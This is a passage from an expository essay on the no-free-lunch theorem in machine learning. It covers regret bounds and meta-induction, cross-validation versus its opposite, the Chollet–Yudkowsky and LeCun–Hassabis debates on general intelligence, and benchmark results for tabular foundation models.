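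These improvements don't affect the uniform average. Once a learner stops making mistakes, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so each finite beginning has at most one continuation on which the learner makes no further mistakes. The learner therefore succeeds on only countably many sequences, which, like the computable ones, have total probability 0 under the state-uniform prior.

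Belot also considers a looser standard, under which a learner succeeds if its share of wrong predictions shrinks to zero, even if it never stops making mistakes. Each learner then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these still form a meagre set. This means that if two players take turns adding blocks of outcomes to a sequence, the second player can always make the learner fail. On each turn, the second player adds enough wrongly predicted outcomes that at least half of all predictions so far are mistakes, so the share of mistakes never shrinks to zero.

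Belot takes such results to show that failure is "incomparably more common" than success, but common in this sense doesn't mean likely. The sequences with a limiting frequency of exactly one half also form a meagre set, because a player can keep adding tasty bowls until they make up 90% of the total, but the state-uniform prior gives those sequences probability 1.

Dominance has two weaknesses as a guide to choosing a learner. First, a learner that is wrong for the first billion mornings can still count as successful. Second, one can improve "always tasty" in countless ways, because the construction works with any list of extra sequences, however bizarre. Choosing among these improvements requires a view about which sequences are worth getting right.

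### Keeping up with the best of a hundred

Regret compares the number of mistakes a learner makes over a finite series of predictions with the number made by the best rule in a given set. Suppose someone has 100 rules for predicting breakfasts and 10,000 mornings on which to use them. A learner that combines the rules can come close to the best rule's total without knowing in advance which rule that is.

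A standard method gives every rule a weight of 1 at the start and multiplies the weight by $e^{-\eta}$ after each mistake. Each morning, the learner picks a rule at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follows it. With $N$ rules, $T$ rounds and $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, the learner's expected number of mistakes $L$ and the best rule's number of mistakes $L^*$ satisfy

$$L - L^* \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

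For $N = 100$ and $T = 10{,}000$, each mistake reduces a rule's weight by about 6%, and the bound is $\sqrt{5{,}000\cdot4.605}$, or about 152 mistakes, which is 1.5% of the rounds. If the best rule makes 1,000 mistakes, the learner makes at most about 1,152 in expectation.

The proof follows the total weight, which starts at $N$ and ends no lower than the weight of the best rule, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. In each round, the learner's chance of a mistake is the share of the weight on rules that are wrong. When this share is $p$, the total weight is multiplied by at most $e^{-\eta p + \eta^2/8}$, by a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding. Over all rounds, this gives

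$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2T/8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small $\eta$ makes the learner slow to drop bad rules, and a large one makes it overreact to chance. The chosen value balances the two effects, so that each adds about 76 mistakes.

The bound holds for every sequence. The expectation is over the learner's own random choices, with no distribution over problems.

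Imitating the rule with the best record doesn't work. Suppose the only rules are "always tasty" and "never tasty", and the learner follows "always tasty" when they are tied. On NTNTNT..., whichever rule the learner follows fails next, so over 10,000 mornings it makes 10,000 mistakes, while each rule makes 5,000. The random method makes at most about 5,059 mistakes in expectation. This bound holds only if the outcome doesn't depend on the learner's random choice that morning.

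### Meta-induction

Schurz uses guarantees of this kind in meta-induction, his response to Hume. Meta-induction applies induction to prediction methods instead of events, by giving more weight to the methods that have predicted best so far. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach tried to show that ordinary induction is the best anyone can do, but he could not rule out that a clairvoyant would do better. Schurz can allow for this possibility, because a meta-inductivist will start to follow a clairvoyant whose predictions are available.

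Schurz prefers a version without random choices. It predicts a weighted average, such as "tasty with probability 0.7", and its loss can be the distance from the true outcome. When nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be, its average loss exceeds that of the best of $m$ methods over $n$ rounds by at most

$$1.77\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

For 100 methods and 10,000 rounds, that is about 3.8 percentage points. The difference can't stay above any fixed positive level as the number of rounds grows, even if the methods' success rates never stabilize or some methods are designed to mislead the learner.

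This guarantee concerns optimality, not reliability, so meta-induction may do badly if every available method does badly. Schurz therefore argues only that meta-induction is worth using on top of whatever other methods one has, not that the future will resemble the past.

The combining learner's bound is compatible with the equal-average theorem. Suppose all sequences are equally likely and the 100 rules make their mistakes independently. Each rule then makes 5,000 mistakes on average over 10,000 mornings, with a standard deviation of 50, and the luckiest rule makes about 4,875 on average. The combining learner averages 5,000, as the theorem requires, so it trails the luckiest rule by about 125 on average, which is within the bound of 152. The bound does not imply that the learner will beat chance in such a world.

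In his reply to Wolpert, Schurz points out that the state-uniform prior gives probability 0 to the worlds where meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run. He accepts that meta-induction has small short-run losses while it finds the best method. He thinks these losses are worthwhile because meta-induction can do very well in regular environments and avoids large losses in hostile ones. Preferring this pattern of results is reasonable, but a uniform average doesn't favour it, because the many small losses cancel the few large gains, as they did for the cautious inductive learner in White's argument.

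*Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) presents the justification of ordinary induction as a further step. Inductive methods have had the best record so far, so meta-induction favours them. Schurz thinks this avoids Hume's circle because the justification of meta-induction is mathematical. He also addresses Sterkenburg's challenge to this argument. Even if the argument works, it supports favouring induction only for as long as induction stays ahead, which the regret bound does not guarantee.

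### Head-to-head comparisons

Wolpert accepts the regret bounds but denies that they solve Hume's problem. He calls them a kind of "free lunch" that he and Macready described in 1997. The equal-average theorem covers each learner's average separately, so it doesn't determine whether learners do well on the same problems or on different ones.

An example with two breakfasts shows why this matters. One learner always predicts "tasty". The other predicts "not tasty" on the first morning, and on the second it predicts whatever happened on the first.

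| History | Mistakes of "always tasty" | Mistakes of "not tasty, then repeat" |
|---|---|---|
| TT | 0 | 1 |
| TN | 1 | 2 |
| NT | 1 | 1 |
| NN | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in two and two mistakes in one, so they are equal when judged separately. But "always tasty" makes fewer mistakes than the repeating learner in two histories and more in only one, so anyone who counts wins will prefer it. In that one history it makes two more mistakes, while the repeating learner is never behind by more than one. Someone who wants to limit the largest shortfall will therefore prefer the repeating learner.

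Wolpert calls differences in the largest shortfall "head-to-head minimax" distinctions. In the example with 100 rules, the combining learner can't trail any rule by more than 152 mistakes in expectation, but a single rule can trail the combining learner by thousands. Wolpert explains the effect as imitation of the best method, but Schurz points out that imitating the best method doesn't give this protection on every sequence. The alternating mornings are an example.

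Wolpert doubts that such distinctions help anyone choose a learner. In conventional Bayesian decision theory, one chooses the learner with the lowest expected loss, which depends only on that learner's own losses, not on how they compare with another learner's on the same problem. He suggests that head-to-head differences might matter more in natural selection, where organisms compete with each other.

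This is a good reply to someone who already has a prior. A person who is sure that all sequences are equally likely gains nothing by combining rules. But calculating expected loss requires a prior, and Wolpert doesn't offer one that people should adopt. Someone without a prior may still want to avoid relying on a bad method when a much better one is available, and the regret bound limits how much they can lose by doing so.

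Wolpert also considers the guarantees weak for actual science, because scientists compare only a few theories and don't switch after every experiment. Comparing only three theories does lower the bound on regret over 10,000 rounds, from 152 mistakes to 74. But doing almost as well as the best of three theories is little use if all three are poor.

Lengthening the list to a million rules raises the bound over 10,000 rounds to only 263 mistakes, although keeping track of that many rules takes a lot of computing. But the bound becomes useless if the list contains a rule for each of the $2^T$ possible sequences. One rule would then always be perfect, and the bound would be about $0.59\,T$, which is higher than a coin flip's expected regret of $0.5\,T$ against that rule.

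Schurz allows the list to grow over time if it grows more slowly than exponentially. He also restricts the comparison to accessible methods, as Ebtekar and colleagues later did, but which methods are accessible depends on what people have thought of so far. Two meta-inductivists with different lists can make different predictions from the same data and both satisfy their bounds. As with the Solomonoff prior, the guarantee doesn't show that either list contains a good predictor.

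### Learners that also take a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald centre the comparison on the choice of a model, which is a set of candidate rules or probability distributions that represents the user's assumptions. They distinguish data-only learners, which turn data directly into predictions, from model-dependent learners, which also need a model as input. "Repeat yesterday" is data-only. Empirical risk minimisation, one of the most common methods in machine learning, is model-dependent because the user gives it a set of rules and it picks the one with the fewest mistakes on the training data.

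The standard for a model-dependent learner is how well it does relative to the model it receives. If the training examples and new cases are independent draws from the same source, the expected error of empirical risk minimisation exceeds that of the best of $N$ rules by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. For 100 rules and 10,000 examples, that is 1.5 percentage points.

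This equals the regret per round, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald's proof also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, but the guarantees differ. The regret bound holds for any sequence but covers only the rounds that have been played, whereas the bound for empirical risk minimisation covers new cases but assumes that they come from the same source as the old ones.

By the same calculation, a learner that picks the rule with the *most* mistakes on the training data has an expected error within 1.5 percentage points of the worst rule's. If the best of the 100 rules has an error of 5% and the worst has 60%, minimising mistakes gives an expected error of at most 6.5%, and maximising them gives at least 58.5%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that, of the two, only the minimising learner has a justification relative to the model.

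The existence theorem still applies once the user has supplied a model, because the learner and the model together form a data-only learner. This combined learner will fail on some target that the same algorithm could have learned with a different model, but no learner choosing from the same 100 rules can beat it by more than the margin. The inductive bias therefore comes explicitly from the model.

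Bayesian learning has the same structure, with a prior as the extra input. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that if the prior expresses someone's actual beliefs, it makes no sense to tell that person that doing the opposite is equally justified.

### Cross-validation and its opposite

Cross-validation is a good test of this view because Wolpert's main example in 1996 was its tie with anti-cross-validation. Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, used numerical examples to show that cross-validation, like every other algorithm, does not suit every prior. Goutte (1997), in *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation*, replied that a stricter use of the method can give the expected results on simple examples.

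The eight kinds of oatmeal show how the tie arises. Suppose the training data contain six of the eight kinds, chosen at random, and the two candidate learners are "always tasty" and "never tasty". Neither candidate uses the data, so cross-validation picks the one with fewer mistakes on the six kinds, and anti-cross-validation picks the one with more. Both choose at random if the candidates make equally many mistakes. The table gives the average errors of cross-validation and anti-cross-validation on the two unseen kinds.

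| Tasty kinds among the eight | Number of targets | Error of cross-validation | Error of anti-cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 7 | 16 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 or 6 | 56 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 or 5 | 112 | 0.554 | 0.446 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| Average over the 256 targets | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Anti-cross-validation wins on 182 of the 256 targets, but by smaller margins on average. It does well on balanced targets because there are so few kinds of bowl. If four kinds are tasty and the training data contain all four, the remaining kinds are all bad.

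This effect almost disappears in a larger world. Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no features, so about a trillion equally common inputs, and 10,000 training examples. If half of the inputs are tasty, seeing a few more tasty ones in training hardly changes the proportion among the rest. Both procedures then have an error within one in ten million of 1/2, so anti-cross-validation no longer wins by much. But if three quarters of the inputs are tasty, cross-validation still wins by a large margin, with an error of about 0.25 compared with about 0.75 for anti-cross-validation.

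Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove a more general version of this. A simple form of cross-validation trains each of $m$ algorithms on half of the $n$ examples and picks the result with the lowest error on the other half. Its expected error is at most $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$ above that of the best algorithm trained on half the data. With 100 algorithms and 10,000 examples, this margin is 2.1 percentage points. The expected error of anti-cross-validation is within the same margin of the worst algorithm's.

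Under equal weights, both procedures must still have an average off-training-set error of 1/2. When there are so many inputs that the seen ones hardly matter, this is possible only if even the best and worst candidates have expected errors close to 1/2. The procedures therefore tie because, on nearly all targets, no candidate predicts much better than chance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive a similar result for empirical risk minimisation and its opposite, without any prior. Empirical risk minimisation can do worse than chance while its opposite does better only if every candidate's error is within a small margin of 1/2, so the opposite can win only by a small amount.

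Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it an "aberration" to treat a method that leads to the best available predictions as no more justified than one that leads to the worst. This seems right for large problems with a reasonable number of candidates. It doesn't refute Wolpert's mathematics, and he had already noted in his 1995 working paper that cross-validation may have better minimax properties. He also found there that, under one "very natural restriction" on the learners, one should use anti-cross-validation. That result averages over the guesses that learners might make, whereas Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep the candidates fixed. They know of no condition under which the opposite of empirical risk minimisation does better with the same model.

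Schurz argues instead that if anti-cross-validation does well, a meta-inductivist who can see its predictions will learn to follow it, so the comparison is unfair only while the meta-inductivist can't see them. But a meta-inductivist with anti-cross-validation on its list of methods also has an opposite that isn't on the list. Like Belot's learners, this meta-inductivist can keep improving without becoming the best.

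Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that their approach has a bias of its own, apart from the model. They prefer the rule that has done best so far because they assume that new cases come from the same source as past ones, and they call this preference a "meta-bias". If the source changes, for example because the cook leaves, the rule with the fewest past mistakes may be the wrong one to trust.

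The model also has to be small enough. If it contains every possible target, $\ln N$ is about 0.69 times the number of inputs, and the margin stays above 1/2 until there are more training examples than inputs. So the user has to leave some targets out, and the guarantee doesn't determine which ones. If the user picks a poor model, the predictions will be close to the best that model allows.

For some methods it is hard even to say what the model is. A nearest-neighbour learner labels a new bowl using the labels of the most similar bowls it has seen, without choosing from an explicit set of rules. Deep learning does have a set of rules, all the functions that the network can compute, but this set is usually so large that it excludes almost nothing. The bias comes mostly from training, which steers the network towards certain solutions among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald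 concede that the algorithm and the model cannot be cleanly separated in this case.

A finished network can still be one of the candidates. If a hospital tests two programs on 5,000 of its X-rays and picks the one with fewer mistakes, the expected error of its choice is at most 0.8 percentage points above that of the better program. The hospital doesn't have to know how either program works or what its designers assumed, but neither program can have trained on the test X-rays, and future patients must come from the same source as those in the test.

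## Whether the theorem rules out a superior general learner

A hospital can test two programs on the same X-rays and find that one is better, and nobody thinks the equal-average theorem rules this out. The theorem comes up more often in a larger dispute about general learners, which are single algorithms designed to do well on many kinds of problem without being redesigned for each. Some researchers conclude from the theorem that no general learner can outperform others, or even that general intelligence can't exist.

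### The premise that carries the argument

According to the theorem, every learner has the same error on unseen inputs when that error is averaged uniformly over all possible learning problems. The argument against a superior general learner is that it would need a lower error on that average, so it can't exist.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that is about as broadly capable as people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) starts from the result that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all problems. It concludes that an algorithm that does well on some tasks must do poorly on the others, and that there is "no distribution-independent notion" of general learning. On this view, we have to say which tasks come up and how often before we can call a learner general.

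That conclusion is right about averages, since an average needs weights. But it still allows a learner to be better than its rivals over a very broad range of tasks. Ruling out such a learner requires the second step of the argument, that generality means doing well on an average that weights every possible problem equally.

The theorem doesn't support that step, which amounts to an odd definition of "general". A general practitioner treats many of the diseases people get, not every disease that someone could describe. Measured by the uniform average, a person is no more general a learner than a program that finds the pattern in the data and predicts the opposite. Anyone who accepts the definition also has to defend weighting all problems equally, which is difficult.

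### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The best-known version of the argument is in François Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until they far surpass human intelligence. Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem, because no problem-solving algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems.

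Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argued only that Chollet's arguments don't exclude an intelligence explosion, not that one will happen. He also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to make claims about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign".

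Yudkowsky accepts that no predictor beats chance if every sequence is equally likely. He then compares predictors of coin flips that differ in how many kinds of coin they can handle. One always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another uses Laplace's rule to learn the coin's bias from the flips. The table adds a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2, and shows each predictor's expected log loss in bits over 1,000 flips.

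| True chance of heads | Always 0.5 | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,004 |
| 0.73 | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| 0.07 | 1,000 | 1,789 | 371 |

The specialist beats Laplace's rule by only about 4 bits on its own coin, and does worse by more than 1,400 bits on the coin with a 7% chance of heads. A fair coin makes all sequences equally likely, so the first row is also the uniform average, and there Laplace's rule is about 4 bits worse than the best predictor. Learners can differ on this average because the equal-average theorem covers counts of mistakes, not log loss. The ability to learn any bias therefore adds about 4 bits of loss in a random world and removes hundreds in the other two.

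Laplace's rule is still narrow. On a sequence that repeats HTT, it settles on a probability of 1/3 for heads, while a person soon predicts every flip. Yudkowsky therefore ranks people above Laplace's rule. He ranks an ideal Solomonoff predictor, which no computer can run, above people. He calls this ranking informal. It is based on how many environments a predictor does well in, counting only the kinds the real world is likely to produce.

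This answers Chollet's use of the theorem by rejecting the definition of "general". It assumes that the world has regularities and will keep having them, so it isn't an a priori answer. But Chollet needed that assumption too, because his essay was about what machines will be able to do in this world. A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* made the point without mathematics, saying that a machine that outperforms humans in this universe would be just as helpless as they are in a purely random one, but that this hardly seems relevant.

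Chollet's second argument doesn't depend on the theorem. He wrote that all the intelligent systems we know of are specialised, and that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, because the brain has built-in assumptions about hands, a mouth and a moving head.

Yudkowsky thinks this could be true of the part of the brain that controls movement. It might resemble the predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, whatever it observes. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also gives 0.73 but would drop to 0.13 after another 1,000 flips with 7% heads. Either way, he expects that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-like robot, as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. People can also walk on the Moon, where none of their ancestors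 lived, because induction still works there.

Specialisation comes in degrees. Chollet's examples show that human abilities are limited, but a limited learner can still be much more general than an octopus.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had a similar dispute. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence makes no sense as a concept, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to search through many lines of play.

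Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, which he took to be the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he thought brains are extremely general because they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. He wrote that such a system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

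The distinction between general and universal is good, but the appeal to Turing machines doesn't establish as much as Hassabis wanted. A Turing machine can run any program someone gives it, but learning means finding the right program from data. For every computable predictor, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which the predictor fails, however much time and data it has. A Turing machine can also run a terrible learner, such as one that always expects patterns to break. Hassabis's examples from history are better evidence, because people have learned chess, calculus and aircraft design without evolving for any of them.

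Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They answer Hassabis that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny part of the possible problems. They write that "we can represent an infinitesimal fraction" of the space of functions, and argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

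Every physical system can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible functions. With 60 yes-or-no features, there are $2^{60}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{18}$, and so about $2^{10^{18}}$ possible functions. A machine with a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) bits of memory has only $2^{10^{15}}$ states, so it can represent at most that many functions. Since the fraction is practically zero for a brain, an octopus and any future computer, it can't show that one is more specialised than another. It also gives every function the same weight.

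### Definitions of general intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem mainly against definitions of AGI. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they list seven well-known definitions that fail. Four fail because they call human abilities general, or limit "general" to tasks that people do or pay for. One fails because it is hard to assess. The theorem matters only for the other two, which they reject as infeasible.

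They state the theorem as the claim that no single algorithm "works best for every problem". This is weaker than the equal-average theorem but enough to support their most careful conclusion, that no system can be good at every computable task. A definition that required this would be impossible to meet.

But it isn't clear that either definition requires it. One, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, requires human-level performance or better on "a wide range of tasks", which a system could achieve while failing at countless others. In the other, from 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure covers all computable environments but gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. An agent can therefore score highly while doing badly in many complicated environments,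 and equal uniform averages don't affect the score.

Goldfeder and colleagues' alternative is also very broad. They call it superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. If equal uniform averages ruled out superior general learners, they would rule out this one too, since its average off-training-set error over all targets is also 1/2. It avoids this objection because its designers would care only about useful tasks, and anyone who defends AGI can say the same.

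Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". Both sides expect machines to learn many different tasks better than people do. They disagree about whether such a machine should be one broad system or a collection of specialists, which depends on how much performance a system loses by being broad.

### Four different claims

People use "no free lunch" for at least four claims, which need different kinds of support.

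The theorem proves that all learners have the same average performance when every problem is weighted equally. It follows that every learner fails on some problem, which the existence theorem also proves without weighting the problems. So no learner is best on every problem.

The theorem does not imply that a learner must use more memory or energy, or lose accuracy, to handle a broader range of problems. Its proof treats a learner only as a rule from data to predictions, so two learners tie on the uniform average even if one has a million times the resources. A trade-off between breadth and skill may well exist, but it would have to come from facts about brains, computers or the tasks themselves.

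The theorem also doesn't imply that a general learner must be inferior on the problems people care about. It fixes a learner's total error over all targets, so a learner can do well on those problems as long as its error on the rest brings the total to the fixed amount.

### A thousand inputs

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and two labels, which gives $2^{1000}$ possible targets. By the counting argument for short programs, fewer than $2^{101}$ of them have a description of at most 100 bits. Now suppose a learner has an expected off-training-set error of 0.25 on every one of these. To keep its uniform average at 1/2, it must do worse than 1/2 on the other targets, by an average amount $d$ that satisfies

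$$d \;<\; \frac{0.25\cdot 2^{101}}{2^{1000}-2^{101}} \;\approx\; 2^{-901} \;<\; 10^{-270}.$$

If there are nearly as many short descriptions as the bound allows, the learner has half the error of random guessing on more than 10^30 targets. In exchange, it does worse than random guessing on average across the other targets, but by too little for anyone ever to measure.

Such a learner exists, at least in theory. It trains on 400 of the inputs, chosen at random, and has a list of every target that has a short description. It picks any target on the list that fits the 400 labels. If none fits, it flips a coin to label each unseen input.

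Suppose the true target is on the list. A candidate with at least 150 mistakes among the 600 unseen inputs fits the training data only if none of its mistakes are in the training sample, which has probability at most $0.6^{150}$, or about $5\times10^{-34}$. There are fewer than $2.6\times10^{30}$ candidates, so the chance that any such candidate fits is below 0.2%. If none does, the learner makes at most 149 mistakes, an error rate of 24.8%, so its expected error overall is below 0.25. Nobody could search a list that long, but the theorem doesn't limit computing time.

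For a target drawn uniformly, the chance that any rule on the list fits its 400 labels is below $2^{-299}$, so the learner nearly always flips coins, which gives an expected error of exactly 1/2. It does worse than that only when a target agrees with a short rule on all 400 training inputs but disagrees with it on most of the others, as with Goodman's "grue".

In those cases it can do very badly, since $d$ is an average and not a limit on the error for each target. Someone who expected mostly deceptive targets would be right to avoid this learner. The arithmetic shows that a learner can be much better than chance on an enormous variety of problems without being noticeably worse on average over the rest. It doesn't show that the targets people meet have short descriptions, though the experiments that compressed real labels suggest that many do.

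### The argument from finite energy

Goldfeder and colleagues present a second argument as another way to state the theorem. A system that directs finite energy at a finite set of tasks will do better on them than one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task approaches zero.

This argument is separate from the theorem because it concerns a budget, which the theorem doesn't include. It also depends on each task needing energy of its own, which isn't true of tasks that share a method. Children learn the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, instead of memorising all million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999. Their method takes far less effort to learn and works for infinitely many sums, so the learning effort per sum approaches zero while accuracy stays the same.

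The argument is much stronger for tasks that compete. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help if the tasks share structure, but they point to "negative transfer", where training a network on one task makes it worse at another. They add that some large models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, which they take as evidence that sharing all parameters equally across tasks doesn't work well. In their view, the same AI shouldn't fold both proteins and laundry.

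They make a large exception for systems that contain specialised parts. Suppose a general system consists of 1,000 specialists and tests them all on 10,000 examples of a new problem. Picking the one with the fewest mistakes gives an expected error at most 1.9 percentage points above that of the best specialist, by the bound for empirical risk minimisation. The greater difficulty is building and running 1,000 specialists, and how much work that takes depends on how much they can share.

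Biology is the other main source of evidence for a trade-off. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote in 2017 that "Superintelligence is a free lunch, and there are no free lunches" (the line appears in *Intelligence is not Artificial*). He argued that a mutation which makes an organism fitter in one environment makes it less fit in others. Goldfeder and colleagues cite ecologists who found that generalist species never have the ideal traits for any one environment.

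The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that the constraints on evolved brains need not apply to artificial systems. For example, the skull limits brain size, but engineers can add memory to a computer. Adding memory doesn't remove all trade-offs, because a specialist could use it too. But the finite-energy argument compares systems with equal budgets, and budgets are seldom equal in practice. A system that does many jobs can attract far more money, data and computing power than one that does only one.

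Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It shows that a system designed for one problem can be extremely good at it. To show that breadth hurts performance, one would also need an example of a general system that did worse with similar resources.

The history of image recognition favors methods with less built-in knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues recount that neural networks that assumed little more than convolution and a few symmetries greatly outperformed earlier methods built on hand-designed features, and have since largely given way to networks with even less built-in structure. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this pattern but reply that a system may need to know less and less about proteins in advance and still benefit from working only on proteins. Their reply is reasonable, but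 it makes the case for specialists depend on comparisons of actual systems.

### One network for every table

Predictions from tables provide some of the best comparisons, because researchers have run many methods on the same data. A typical task is to predict which customers in a bank's table will leave. For years the standard methods were gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the ones before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known versions. Users train them from scratch on each table and often tune their settings for it.

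A tabular foundation model is a single neural network meant for all tables. Its developers write a program that generates artificial tables, typically by making some columns depend on others through random chains of cause and effect. The network trains on many of these tables, learning to fill in missing labels. After training, its parameters stay fixed. Given a real table, it reads the labelled rows together with the unlabelled ones and predicts the missing labels.

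The generator is in effect a prior that weights learning problems very unequally. If it had drawn every label by an independent coin flip, the network could have learned only to give each label a probability of 1/2. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator designed to produce especially varied tables. Without tuning, its network did better on two large benchmarks than an earlier foundation model that had been tuned, combined with copies of itself and trained further on real data.

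One of those benchmarks was TabArena. According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), it contains 51 selected datasets and runs conventional methods with default settings, with tuned settings, and as ensembles of several tuned versions. This makes it a fairly demanding test for a network that nobody has adjusted to the data.

Recent foundation models pass this test easily. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, the network won at least 80% of its comparisons with tuned and ensembled CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost. It won 56% of its comparisons with AutoGluon, an automated system that had four hours to tune and combine many models. *TabFM* (2026) describes another network, trained only on artificial tables, that also beat tuned automated systems across the 51 datasets.

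In September 2026, Prior Labs released a successor. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the new model ranked first among 89 methods on TabArena. The version that uses extra computing time on each prediction beat the best method that wasn't a foundation model in 96% of their comparisons.

Comparisons in single fields are less one-sided. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, the strongest conventional method for this purpose. TabPFN-3 was better at predicting whether borrowers default on 13 of 14 datasets, and at predicting how much lenders lose when they do on 6 of 7. But in medicine, *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports the following scores, where higher is better:

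| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 ± 0.022 | 0.842 ± 0.028 |
| Heart | 0.885 ± 0.041 | 0.901 ± 0.029 |
| MIMIC | 0.819 ± 0.005 | 0.792 ± 0.010 |
| eICU | 0.792 ± 0.002 | 0.759 ± 0.005 |

TabPFN-3's leads on the first two datasets are smaller than the spread of the results, so they are weak evidence that it performs better there. XGBoost's leads on MIMIC and eICU, two large collections of intensive-care records, are much larger than the spread.

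These two losses fit a wider pattern. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes harder tests. In a grouped test, the test rows come from a group missing from the training data, such as another hospital. In a temporal test, they come from a later period. The three foundation models in the study did best on small tables with randomly chosen test rows, but trees and conventional neural networks beat them on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs, so they were reporting weaknesses in their own company's product.

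TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed the gap. It ranks first overall on BeyondArena, although neural networks tuned and ensembled for each dataset are still better on grouped, temporal and large data. On grouped and temporal tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matches its best rivals. Prior Labs achieved this partly by adjusting the generator to produce more grouped data, wide tables and columns with many categories.

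That supports Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that performance gains require assumptions about the problems. The network improved on these tables because its developers gave it a more suitable bias. But it is still one fixed network that beats methods trained separately for each table, and it kept its lead on ordinary tables while improving on grouped data.

Boosted trees are also general learners, since the same program works for bank customers and heart patients. They are specialised here because they are trained and tuned on each table. The comparison therefore shows that, on many tables, a learner can do well without adapting its parameters to each problem. It doesn't show how either method would compare with, for example, a model of heart disease that cardiologists had built by hand.

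### Language models and specialists

A tabular foundation model is a specialist compared with a large language model, which can read a table as text but can also translate a poem. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviews comparisons between language models and more specialised systems. On tables, language models have their clearest advantage when labelled examples are extremely scarce, perhaps because they can use what they have read about the table's subject, such as the effects of high blood pressure. The review finds that specialised methods for tables match or outperform them when there are more examples, so language models replace these methods only in a narrow set of cases.

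Generality and specialisation can also work together. *TabFM* used Google's language model Gemini 3.8 Flash to choose how to clean each dataset and which new columns to compute from the old ones. This raised the system's score further without changing the network's parameters. Adapting to the individual dataset still helped, but a general system did the adapting, so it is hard to say whether this result counts for or against specialisation.

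### Which problems a benchmark counts

A leaderboard is also an average over problems, usually with equal weights. The win rates in the TabPFN-3.5 report, for example, weight every dataset in a benchmark equally. But people choose the datasets for a leaderboard, whereas the equal-average theorem averages over all possible problems.

BeyondArena kept 142 of the 1,128 datasets it started with. It dropped duplicates, datasets that did not represent a real application, those that nobody had published for prediction, those whose labels came from a deterministic function, and tasks for which tabular methods weren't a sensible choice. These are good reasons, but some required judgement, as BeyondArena acknowledges, and other people might have kept a different set.

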